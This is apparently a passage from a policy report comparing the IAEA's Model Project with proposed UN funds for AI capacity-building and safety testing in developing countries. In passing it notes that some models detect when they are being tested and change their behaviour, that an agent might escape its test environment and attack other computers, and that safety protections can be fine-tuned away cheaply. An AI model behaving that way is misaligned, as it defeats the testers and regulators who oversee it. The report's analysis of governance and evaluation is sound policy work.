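Evaluators could count smaller incidents, such as missing radioactive sources, but a better regulator notices a larger share of them, so reported incidents can rise even as safety improves. If a country loses 20 sources a year and its regulator notices a quarter of the losses, it reports five. If a better regulator halves the losses to ten and notices 80 percent of them, the country reports eight, an increase of 60 percent.

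States also choose whether to take part, and this can bias a comparison in either direction. A government that volunteers may already care about safety and would have improved anyway. But the Model Project invited states with known weaknesses, so comparing them with other states afterwards could make the project look harmful.

It is also hard to assign credit when several donors help the same regulator. Ghana's regulator had help from the IAEA and the EU, and Bangladesh's from Russia, India and the IAEA. If three donors work on the same regulation, each can report it as a success, and a reader who adds up their reports will count three regulations. An evaluator can avoid this by assessing the combined effect of all the help, but each donor would then learn little about its own contribution.

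### How to get more out of the Model Project

The Model Project offers a better comparison because states joined it at different times, from 1994 onwards. Researchers could compare changes in the early states with changes in the states that had not joined yet. A simple version of the model is

Sᵢₜ = aᵢ + cₜ + b·Mᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

S measures safety in country i in year t, and M is 1 once the country has joined and 0 before. The term a allows for lasting differences between countries, c for changes that affect all countries in a given year, and e for everything else. The aim is to estimate b, the average change in S associated with joining.

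Suppose the share of radiotherapy sources that inspectors visited each year rose from 30 to 55 percent in states that joined in 1996, and from 40 to 50 percent in states that had not yet joined. The estimated effect would be 25 minus 10, or 15 percentage points. Researchers should use only states that have not yet joined as the comparison, because if a state that joined in 1996 is still improving in 2002, comparing later joiners with it would make the project look less effective than it was.

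Researchers should measure safety with records that also exist for countries outside the project, because the project graded only its participants. They could use the dates of laws, inspection records, and workers' doses measured by laboratories. They could also compare manufacturers' records of the radiation sources they shipped with the regulator's inventory. For the years before 1994, they could use reports from the IAEA's advisory teams. Finding comparable records for every country would probably be the hardest part of the study.

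The states that joined later were not a random group either, since some already had fairly developed systems. Researchers would need to check that early and late joiners were improving at similar rates before 1996, and could leave out countries preparing to join the EU. They could also look at something the project should not have affected, such as inspections of industrial boilers. If those improved at the same time, better government in general might explain both improvements.

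Timing also limits the comparison between early joiners and the states still waiting in 1996. Many of the waiting states had joined by 2001, before a typical early joiner had completed the first Model Project milestone. The comparison would show whether the project sped up laws and licensing, but it would give much weaker evidence about whether the new regulators lasted.

The same data could help test the Conditions for Assistance. States waiting for the IAEA to buy them a radioactive source had an extra reason to set up inspections quickly. If they did so sooner than other participants, the condition probably helped, although states that want a source may also care more about radiation safety.

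The agency could have made evaluation much easier in 1994. It originally planned to start with a few states each year, so most would have had to wait anyway. It could have taken the most dangerous cases first and drawn lots to order the rest. Some ministers would have resented losing a lottery, but their countries would have had the same chance as the others in it, and for several years the agency could have fairly compared the states drawn early with those still waiting.

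## What international AI capacity funds propose to pay for

The United Nations has discussed an international fund for artificial intelligence since 2024, and its Secretary-General wants $3 billion for it. There seems to be no public record of any government, company or foundation contributing or pledging money. The fund did not yet exist in December 2026, so its planners can still build in the fair comparison that the Model Project lacked.

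The plans are mainly about access to the technology. They contain much less about AI safety capacity, meaning a state's ability to test AI systems, set and enforce rules for them, and detect and respond to incidents.

### Two years of proposals

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed, recommended the fund in September 2024. It wanted "to put a floor under the AI divide" by helping countries understand what AI could do for them, adapt models to local needs and join international work on AI. It had found no existing global fund with the scale and mandate to do this.

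Governments did not create the fund when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, later that month. They asked Guterres only for "innovative voluntary financing options" to consider, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks one of the Compact's commitments. His July 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion.

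A month later, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). It did not set up the fund, which would have cost far more.

Guterres asked for funding again in New Delhi in February 2026. He set a target of $3 billion and called it less than 1 percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). That comparison is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July, with delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists stronger capacity and infrastructure among its recurring themes, but listing them does not commit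 anyone to fund them.

In November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The UN's news report, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), still described the fund as one Guterres "has proposed". The summit was unlikely to create it, because the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Guterres, the fund's main advocate, leaves office at the end of December. The next Global Dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

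### Who would pay and who would decide

Under the 2025 plan, the fund would depend on voluntary contributions from governments and philanthropies, as the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund depends on its member states. The United Nations report suggests several ways to raise more, including donations from large technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion in a year at those rates, the platforms would need to handle $6 trillion to $30 trillion of such transactions.

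The model for this is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health organisation. That is close to the sum Guterres wants, but raising it took nearly two decades.

Under another proposal, governments would make legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, and the fund could sell bonds backed by those pledges to get the money early, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does. Creditors could also cancel a country's debt if it invested an equivalent amount in AI.

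A steering committee would guide the fund, with members from donors, UN bodies and other interested groups, including representatives of the recipients. Independent technical panels would assess its investments. The fund could pay grants in stages as countries reached agreed milestones, on the model of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002.

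Much would depend on the choice of milestones. The report's examples for the debt scheme are installing a minimum amount of computing power, training a certain number of AI professionals and writing a national AI strategy. None concerns safety, although donors could easily add one that does, such as having a trained team for AI incidents.

Outsiders might also struggle to tell how much the fund spent on safety, because its financial reports would show only overall spending, although it would publish its decisions. By contrast, the IAEA publishes the share of its assistance that goes to safety and security.

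### Computing power first, rules later

The UN report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at tier 0 to "AI developers" at tier 4. The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. It would pay for a basic supply of computing power, data, reusable models and skills, along with a national strategy and international cooperation.

According to the report, most of these countries are likely to be least developed, landlocked or small island states. The UN counts 92 states in those groups. If the fund divided its money equally among them, each would get roughly $11 million to $33 million. The report gives no separate amounts for computing power, data or anything else on the list.

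It includes no item for testing AI systems or responding to incidents. The closest item is training for legislators, regulators and officials to write effective laws and guidelines. It also mentions conditions for "safe experimentation" but doesn't specify them or their cost.

The tiers have countries using AI before they develop the frameworks to govern it. At tier 1, a country is already trying out AI in health, education and agriculture, while its rules are still "often fragmented". Legal frameworks for accountability and information security come in the step towards tier 3, and frameworks for managing "existing and emerging risks" in the step towards tier 4. The fund could therefore meet its goals and still leave hospitals using AI systems that nobody in the country can check.

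This order is defensible because a government cannot test a model without computers and people who know how to use them, so some of the spending on access would also help with safety. But those people might all work on new applications unless someone also paid for a testing team.

The table compares this plan with later descriptions of what the money should buy. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips used to train and run most AI models.

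| Proposal | Sum | Access | Testing, regulation and incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's report, July 2025 | $1 billion to $3 billion at first | Computing power, data, models, skills and national strategies | Training for officials and regulators; no item for testing or incidents |
| Guterres in New Delhi, February 2026 | $3 billion | Skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" | Not mentioned as a use of the fund |
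| Guterres in Bridgetown, November 2026 | No new sum reported | Skills and resources | Institutions to oversee AI |
| Participants in Bridgetown, November 2026 | No sum reported | Shared regional pools of GPUs | Stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks |

The two descriptions from Bridgetown, in Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), suggest that safety has become more central to the proposal. This may only reflect the audience, since Guterres was speaking at a safety summit, and he does not seem to have published a revised budget.

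### Other announcements

In 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to establish a larger fund, of $60 billion, for the continent. The United Nations report warned that several such announcements came without a clearly identified source of money. Even if the fund covered all 54 African countries, it would leave out 48 vulnerable states in other regions.

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were moving their AI 10 Billion Initiative into implementation in October 2026, beginning with five countries, according to Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*. The organisers hope to mobilise $1 billion or more. In development finance, "mobilise" usually includes loans and private investment, so the figure is probably not a grant budget.

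China is building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Developing countries may soon be able to choose between sponsors, which would make it harder for any one sponsor to insist on safety work.

There is no global fund, but development banks and individual governments already pay for some AI projects in poorer countries. Philanthropies are looking for a role too. A white paper launched in New York during the General Assembly lists independent evaluation, local-language data and technical skills among the things they should finance, according to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). The white paper is one of the few funding proposals to name evaluation directly, but the newspaper reports no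 sum for it.

### Where a country can get help with safety now

The best-known group of government testers is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes the network's joint testing of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Joint tests are a good way to learn, but a country needs people who can take part in them, and Kenya was the only founding member from outside the rich world.

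The UN has a much broader network for AI capacity-building. Early on, Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* listed 14 countries that had nominated institutions, including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Rwanda and Vietnam. The network was formally established in Geneva just before the July Dialogue. By November it had 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). It is unclear how many of them, if any, test AI systems for safety.

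Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* presents the AI Safety Network of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as a way for smaller countries to pool resources and influence.

Germany's development agency offers bilateral training in five modules. Officials learn to write purchasing guidelines, assess the effects of algorithms and design trial schemes in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The United Nations report claims that more than 87 percent of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This claim is hard to take literally because one official rarely implements a national strategy, and the report does not explain how the figure was calculated.

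Incident response is probably the largest gap. UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill cited a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Head Topics. These teams presumably handle cyberattacks in general. A country without one would struggle to recognise that an AI agent had broken into a bank.

Testing also has to be partly local. Gulf News reported that leading speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6 percent in English and above 60 percent in Yoruba. Users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of work by the UN's scientific panel. The panel recommends sets of test questions developed with native speakers. A fund could pay for these out of its data budget, so this safety work would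 not need a separate programme.

### Conditions for sellers, not recipients

Before the Global Dialogue, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies and academics, put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*. The agenda treated the two as separate themes, so delegates could easily discuss one without the other.

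The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked the Dialogue for the global fund, more money for AI infrastructure, capacity-building partnerships and technology transfer. Its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also called for countries to control how others use their national data. None of these requests comes with an offer of safety measures in return. At a meeting on AI diplomacy in February, participants wanted countries to recognise each other's rules to reduce the burden of compliance, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026). Governments with that concern might well see a safety test for funding as an added burden.

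However, some leaders of developing countries do want conditions on AI companies. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed in Bridgetown that a company should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in her country. She also wanted the power to cut off a model in an emergency, which she said "has to be a condition of the sale". French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market, allAfrica reported.

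Large markets could enforce such terms much more easily than Barbados could, because a company could decline to serve Barbados. The terms would also not cover some of the models that poorer countries are most likely to use. The UN's scientific panel recommends adapting openly available models as one affordable route to AI, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). When a ministry downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, there may be no sale to attach a condition to, and the developer cannot switch the model off.

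Donor governments have supported safety capacity in principle. In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models, urging governments to give all regions access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Germany, Canada and the Netherlands among the call's supporters, along with Kenya and South Africa. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed. Donors and developing countries can agree on the goal, but the call does not appear to commit anyone to paying for it.

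The UN has avoided anything that looks like a safety test for recipients. Its plan for the fund promises "national ownership" and demand-driven projects. In an interview with Goldberg before the Bridgetown summit (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*), Gill spoke of making the case for more money for national testing, but "without imposing a single model".

No major donor seems to have said publicly whether it would require a recipient to build safety capacity, or reserve part of its contribution for that work. Even five percent of $3 billion would be $150 million, or about $1.6 million for each of the 92 vulnerable states. The Model Project spent less than a third as much per state on radiation safety, although its dollars were worth more and AI testers may well cost more than radiation inspectors.

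## Which parts of the nuclear model fit AI

A donor that wants an AI fund to build safety capacity can borrow from the IAEA's assistance programme, but the published debate about an "IAEA for AI" offers limited guidance. Most of that debate is about whether an international body could inspect what companies and governments do with the most powerful models, as the IAEA inspects what states do with uranium. Much less of it covers the programme that helped countries control their own hospital machines.

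### The case for and against an "IAEA for AI"

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Supporters of the IAEA as a model point to its standards, inspections, research and promotion of safe use. Most of the works that discuss the idea also stress its limits. Software is harder to track than uranium, AI changes faster than international bodies can respond, and private companies do much of the research. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima left little doubt about how dangerous nuclear weapons were.

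Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues on technical grounds that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI, because AI is intangible and general-purpose, and open-source releases make it even harder to contain. Hatz also reports a reply from Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and thought verification might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips.

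The political objection has held up less well. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no appetite for anything remotely as elaborate as the IAEA. However, the call that Norway and Finland launched in September 2026 also asked UN members to work towards an international institution to set standards and help with verification. Norway's prime minister compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call is still far from creating an agency with a budget and inspectors.

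Wasil (2024) pointed out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports violations, and powerful states decide how to respond. The agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme weakened after the United States withdrew in 2018, although the agency could still inspect.

These objections are weaker against an assistance programme than against an inspectorate. A fund does not have to find hidden data centres before it asks whether a ministry can test the model it wants. Nor does it need the Security Council to enforce its conditions, because it can stop paying. But the ease of copying software is just as serious a problem for assistance, since a fund has little leverage if the recipient can get the same software elsewhere.

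Some writers connect access with safety. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, ask what AI could learn from the IAEA's double role of promoting and controlling a technology. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering access to safe technology to countries that agree to stricter regulation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency that would share benefits and monitor compliance, and a second agreement that would stop states from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan in which certified states would also have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

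Such rules would be far stricter than the Conditions for Assistance, which never stopped a hospital from buying its own radioactive source. They are also better suited to countries that might train frontier models than to countries that want to use existing ones. A least developed country has no frontier training, so it should not have to regulate such training before it can import chips for its health service.

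Hatz concluded that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because knowing which policies would fail is valuable. It helps to compare assistance one feature at a time, because some features relied on the physical properties of radioactive material and others only on competent management.

| Feature | What it relied on in the nuclear cases | Does AI have this? | Possible replacement |
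|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional supply | Sources that poorer states found hard to buy elsewhere | Partly: computing power is scarce, but many models are free | Conditions on funded computing power, hosted models and public contracts |
| Agreed standard | A measurable dose and a stable text | No | Separate limits for each use, with regular retesting |
| Work plan and grades | Clear tasks and a committed government | Yes | The same method, with grades that expire |
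| Legal adoption | A signed agreement, followed by a national law | Partly | Grant terms, then existing health, consumer and data laws |
| Peer review | Experienced regulators with legal powers | Barely | Practical tests of the team under review |
| Pooled experts | Shared technical work and someone at home to act on it | Yes, if governments pay for both | Regional testing and incident teams |
| Phased readiness | Years of construction, with a licence at the end | No | Limits on users and permitted tasks at each stage |

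### What a fund can withhold

The Conditions for Assistance had force because a state that depended on the IAEA could not easily get a cobalt source any other way. States can often get AI models elsewhere. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If a fund refused to pay for a closed model until a country had a regulator, the country might only have to wait about four months for a free model of similar quality.

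Countries can also adapt what they download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, describes smaller open models that run on ordinary servers. One website hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Users can also remove a model's protections against harmful requests in minutes, with a few dozen training examples. In one experiment, researchers did it with ten examples for less than 20 cents. They also succeeded with closed models that companies let customers retrain, so refusing to fund open models would not solve this problem.

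Access to computing power is better suited to conditions because relatively few countries and companies supply it. In a count that Gomes cites, only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and 30 of them offered GPUs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China has about 15 percent. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

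This leverage will probably shrink for countries that only want to run models. The cost of using a system at the level of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold in less than two years. Suppose a fund pays $2 million a year to run a government service. If the price falls tenfold, the government can run the same service for $200,000 and may decide it no longer needs the fund or its conditions. Training large models remains expensive, but few of the poorest countries are likely to ask for that first.

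Private companies are a further complication because a company that hosts an AI model can change it, raise the price or withdraw it after providing access. The IAEA also bought equipment from private manufacturers, but they could not redesign a cobalt source once they had delivered it. AI companies may also refuse to give outside testers the access they need. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that firms may restrict access to stop competitors from imitating their models.

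A fund that buys for many countries could negotiate better terms than any one ministry could. It could demand notice before a model changes, access for testers, and records of serious faults. The fund could instead run models itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses an international laboratory whose licensed partners would offer access to its model in their own countries. A fund could do the same with open models and suspend the service if a partner broke the safety terms.

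Hosted access would give a fund leverage after delivery, which the IAEA has never really had. The agency cannot realistically take back a radiotherapy machine, but a hosting service can close an account in seconds. It should do so rarely, because patients may depend on the service by then. Governments might also refuse to rely on anything a foreign body could switch off.

Public procurement avoids part of that difficulty because the government sets the terms. A health ministry can require test results from any company it pays, including one that builds its product on a free model. That requirement would not cover models that the ministry's own staff download, so the ministry would need an internal rule that applies the same tests to those models.

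Refusing help can also make safety worse. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards providers and tools that nobody monitors. He cites a survey of cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This suggests that a fund should make its supervised service good enough that officials prefer it, although the survey does not prove that the bans caused the use.

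### Setting limits without a common unit

A radiation inspector can compare the reading on a worker's dose badge with a legal limit. AI has no equivalent measure of harm. Nobody can add up the harm from a chatbot recommending the wrong medicine, a fraudster cloning someone's voice, and an AI agent attacking a bank, then compare the total with a national limit.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, considers the difficulty of verification the main weakness of proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but a test can only show that an AI system has a capability, not prove that it lacks one. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Testers may miss the abilities of a system more capable than they are, a problem that inspectors counting centrifuges do not face.

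Rost was writing about safeguards, and AI differs less from radiation safety. For most items in the Model Project's first milestone, assessors asked whether a country had a law, an inventory, enough inspectors and a working licensing system, rather than measuring doses. They could ask the same questions about AI. AI's lack of a common unit causes the most trouble later, when a regulator must decide whether a particular system is safe enough to use.

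For that decision, the regulator could set a different limit for each use. The regulator might measure the share of a health assistant's answers that are dangerous, or the share of valid benefit claims that an automated system rejects. This takes more work than applying one dose limit, but medicines regulators already do something similar when they accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a painkiller.

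AI standards are also less settled than nuclear ones. The IAEA's Basic Safety Standards of 1996 lasted until 2011, long enough for a government to write them into law and train people to apply them. Rost reports that the EU, with a binding AI law and far more money than most countries, has repeatedly missed deadlines for the technical standards that should support that law. Fourteen of its 27 member states had not named a national authority by the deadline. A poorer country that waited for the EU to finish its standards could wait years.

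Separating lasting duties from details that change would be better. A law could contain the duties to test a system before use, report serious faults and keep a way to switch it off. Test questions and numerical limits could go into a technical document that experts revise every year. The IAEA's standard agreement already does something similar, because a recipient accepts safety standards as the agency revises them. But governments might be reluctant to accept yearly revisions unless they had some say in them.

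Civil aviation has a gentler rule, set out in Article 38 of its founding convention, that a country departing from an international standard must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization of the difference. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a proposed design for the Chinese-backed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, says this rule encourages compliance by making departures visible to other states. An AI fund could likewise ask recipients to report where they depart from safety standards. A country might report that it tests health AI systems in only one of its three main languages. The fund would then know what to pay for, as long as countries could answer honestly without automatically losing their grants.

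### Work plans and existing laws

The Model Project's work plans are the easiest part of the nuclear model to reuse for AI, because listing gaps and setting deadlines is not specific to radiation safety. An AI fund that used them would also face the method's main problem, which is that governments passed laws much faster than they enforced them.

The speed of AI development creates a problem that the nuclear program did not face. States in the Model Project took an average of six years to complete the first milestone, 18 times the four-month gap between closed and open AI models. A grade for testing one model could be worthless by the time the country finished its other tasks. A fund should therefore let grades expire after a year, or sooner if the government changes the model. It could also grade a team on whether it can test an unfamiliar system, a skill that lasts longer than knowledge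 of one product.

Countries could adopt AI safety rules in two steps, as they do with the IAEA. Grant terms would apply to the assisted project at once, and a national law would later cover everyone else. Ghana's unfinished nuclear regulations show how slow the second step can be. But many governments could start with laws they already have. A health ministry may already regulate medical devices, and other agencies may enforce consumer and data protection rules. The most urgent legal task may be to confirm that these powers cover software, rather than to write a long AI act.

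The US medicines and medical devices agency, the FDA, had authorised more than 1,250 devices with AI by early 2025, according to Rost. Because some products keep changing, the FDA lets manufacturers agree with it in advance which changes they may make without fresh approval. A health ministry could put a similar list in its contract. For instance, the company might be free to correct a clinic's address but have to ask before replacing the underlying model.

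This precedent has limits. None of the authorised devices used generative AI, and most worked in a narrow field where reviewers could still assess their performance. The FDA can also order companies to change their products. A ministry that copied the procedure without hiring anyone to check the changes would get little benefit.

### Peer reviewers and shared experts

Nuclear peer review works best when experienced regulators examine real decisions and the host wants to improve. It failed in Japan in 2007, when the reviewers learned too little about how the regulator behaved under pressure. Few experienced AI regulators are available to serve as reviewers. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the most capable government testers, but Rost notes that it cannot make a company hand over a model or stop a release. Its staff could therefore teach another country a lot about testing but much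 less about enforcement.

AI allows a kind of review that nuclear safety does not. Nobody can plant a fault in a working reactor to see whether the inspectors find it. With AI, reviewers can copy a small model, hide several faults in the copy and ask the national team to test it. They can then see how many faults the team found and whether it raised false alarms. This test would be much harder to manipulate than a self-assessment. It would not show whether the team could withstand pressure from a minister, so reviewers should also follow a few disputed decisions from start to finish.

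Sharing expertise should be easier for AI than for nuclear safety in one respect, because two countries can run identical copies of a model. Two hospitals with the same type of cobalt machine still have different rooms, staff and maintenance records. A regional team could test a model once for general faults and send the results to every member country. Each country would then add tests for its own languages, medicines and health service. As with dose badge readings, someone in each country must have the authority to act on the results.

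Gomes proposes regional bodies to check compliance, groups of countries that pool technical staff, and separate funding for national evaluation teams. National teams matter because a country with no testers of its own would have to accept the region's judgment on trust. The need to protect sensitive information could also limit what countries share. In a study of nuclear safety cooperation that Hatz summarises, Ding found that complex safety technologies required more trust between countries, because explaining them could expose secrets. Sharing a useful AI test could also require more trust if the test revealed how to break into a government system.

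The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre also fits this need well. Wasil describes how it spreads information during a nuclear emergency and lets countries ask for help. A similar service for AI could warn every country that uses a model as soon as one of them finds a serious fault. It would also help countries that had received no computing power from the fund.

Governments would probably find it harder to keep AI safety experts than to train them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* described these specialists as very scarce in 2023, and companies can pay them far more than most governments can. AI companies could offer regulators free training, but regulators who accepted it would risk becoming dependent on those companies, as happens when a reactor seller trains the buyer's regulator. A fund could reduce that risk by paying for training from several organisations that have no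 product to sell.

### When there is no construction period

The IAEA's milestones approach for nuclear power gives a regulator years to prepare while engineers build the plant. A ministry can launch a chatbot in weeks, and its staff may already be using one. A 10-year timetable would be unreasonable for a chatbot, and so would a rule that nobody may use AI until every institution is ready.

Phases could instead depend on how much harm a system could do. In the first phase, it might serve a few hundred people, with an employee approving every answer. In the next, it could advise the public directly on a limited list of topics. It might book treatment or change medical records without approval only in a later phase. The regulator would check the results of each phase before allowing the next, so it would learn from actual use before the system could do more harm.

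Tying access to safety capacity works for systems that a government chooses to introduce. It does much less about dangers that arise while a company develops a model abroad. Thieves might steal the model, the company might overlook a dangerous ability, or an agent might escape its test environment and attack computers in a country that never bought it. The recipient country's regulator has no authority over the developer's laboratory.

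Countries new to nuclear power also depend on foreign designers, but a reactor stands on their territory and they can refuse to let it start. A country cannot protect itself from a foreign AI agent by refusing a licence to a local hospital. Governments that host the leading developers therefore have to control much of this risk. Belfield thought that regulation of frontier training could focus on 5 to 10 companies, if training continued to need vast computing power. If that is right, testing teams in a hundred other countries would be a poor substitute for good rules in the few countries where those companies work.

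The teams would still be worth funding because they can find faults in a downloaded model, check a company's claims in a local language and help restore services after an attack. These skills are useful whoever supplied the model, whereas a condition on access can lapse when the recipient changes supplier.

### A worked example

Suppose a country of eight million people asks a fund for subsidised computing power for its ministries and universities. It also asks for an assistant that answers the public's health questions by text message, in English and a local language.

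Under a version of the Conditions for Assistance, the fund would check whether the country had adequate safety for the technology it requested. Assessors could use the Model Project's scale, which runs from 0 (no compliance) to 3 (full compliance), with 2 meaning partial compliance and a plan in progress.

| Item | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Power to suspend the assistant | The medical device law covers software, but no official knows how to use it | 1 |
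| Testing | A university team has finished its English tests and is preparing the others on schedule | 2 |
| Reports of harmful answers | Half of the clinics can report them, and the rest will join within six months | 2 |
| Backup service | Nurses already answer the same questions by telephone | 3 |
| Register of other AI systems in public clinics | None | 0 |

The average grade of 1.6 is useless for deciding what to do, because a good telephone service does not make up for missing tests. The fund should require a 3 on each item that patients depend on, and treat a 1 and a 2 alike until the work is finished. By that standard, the assistant is not ready for nationwide use.

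The missing register is harder to judge. It would have counted under the broad rule that the IAEA's consultants proposed in 1993, but the later, narrower rule would apply only to the new assistant. The narrower rule seems better here, since patients should not have to wait while officials catalogue every piece of office software. The fund could pay for the register separately.

The fund could also provide some computing power immediately, rather than after testing, because the university team needs it to run the tests. Meanwhile, five clinics could try the assistant, with a nurse approving each reply. Gomes also suggests funded pilots in national health systems, though his are meant to introduce chips with built-in controls.

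The language requirement would probably do the most good. Suppose the assistant answers a million questions a year, 600,000 in English and 400,000 in the local language, and gives dangerous advice in 1 percent of its English replies and 5 percent of its local-language replies. That is 6,000 dangerous replies in English and 20,000 in the local language, or 2.6 percent overall. If the ministry limited the overall rate to 3 percent, the assistant would pass, even though local-language speakers faced five times the risk. A separate limit for each language would keep the average from hiding this difference.

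Testing has a limit that no grade can remove. Suppose the team asks 300 representative questions in the local language and finds no dangerous replies. If p is the true share of dangerous replies, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, but at that rate the assistant would still give up to 4,000 dangerous replies a year in the local language. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 questions without a single dangerous reply. A doctor who spent five minutes checking each reply would need 2,500 hours.

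The ministry therefore has to monitor the assistant after launch and compare it with what patients have now. If half the calls to the telephone line go unanswered, an imperfect assistant might still save lives. A fund that required the assistant to be perfect would repeat the mistake of delaying a safe radiotherapy machine over paperwork.

The request for computing power is much harder to grade. A cobalt source for radiotherapy has one main purpose, but the same GPUs can serve a crop researcher or a fraudster. *Democratising AI* (2023) recommends weighing risks against benefits before providing large amounts of computing power. The operator could check who its users are, keep records and investigate complaints. It could also record large training runs, but stripping the protections from an existing model would require only a small one.

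The assessors' grades would also apply only to the version they examined. If the company replaced the model a month after launch, the assistant could get worse without any action by officials. The contract would have to require notice of changes and new tests, and the fund would have to be willing to suspend the service if the company ignored these terms. Even then, a model might behave well in tests but differently with patients, and the national team could not inspect how the company had trained it.

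If the fund delayed the national launch for six months, the minister could also lose patience, and the ministry could download an open model, run it on its own servers and launch the assistant anyway. The fund could withhold the rest of the computing power, but it could not stop the launch. The university team whose training the fund had paid for could still test the new model if the ministry allowed it.
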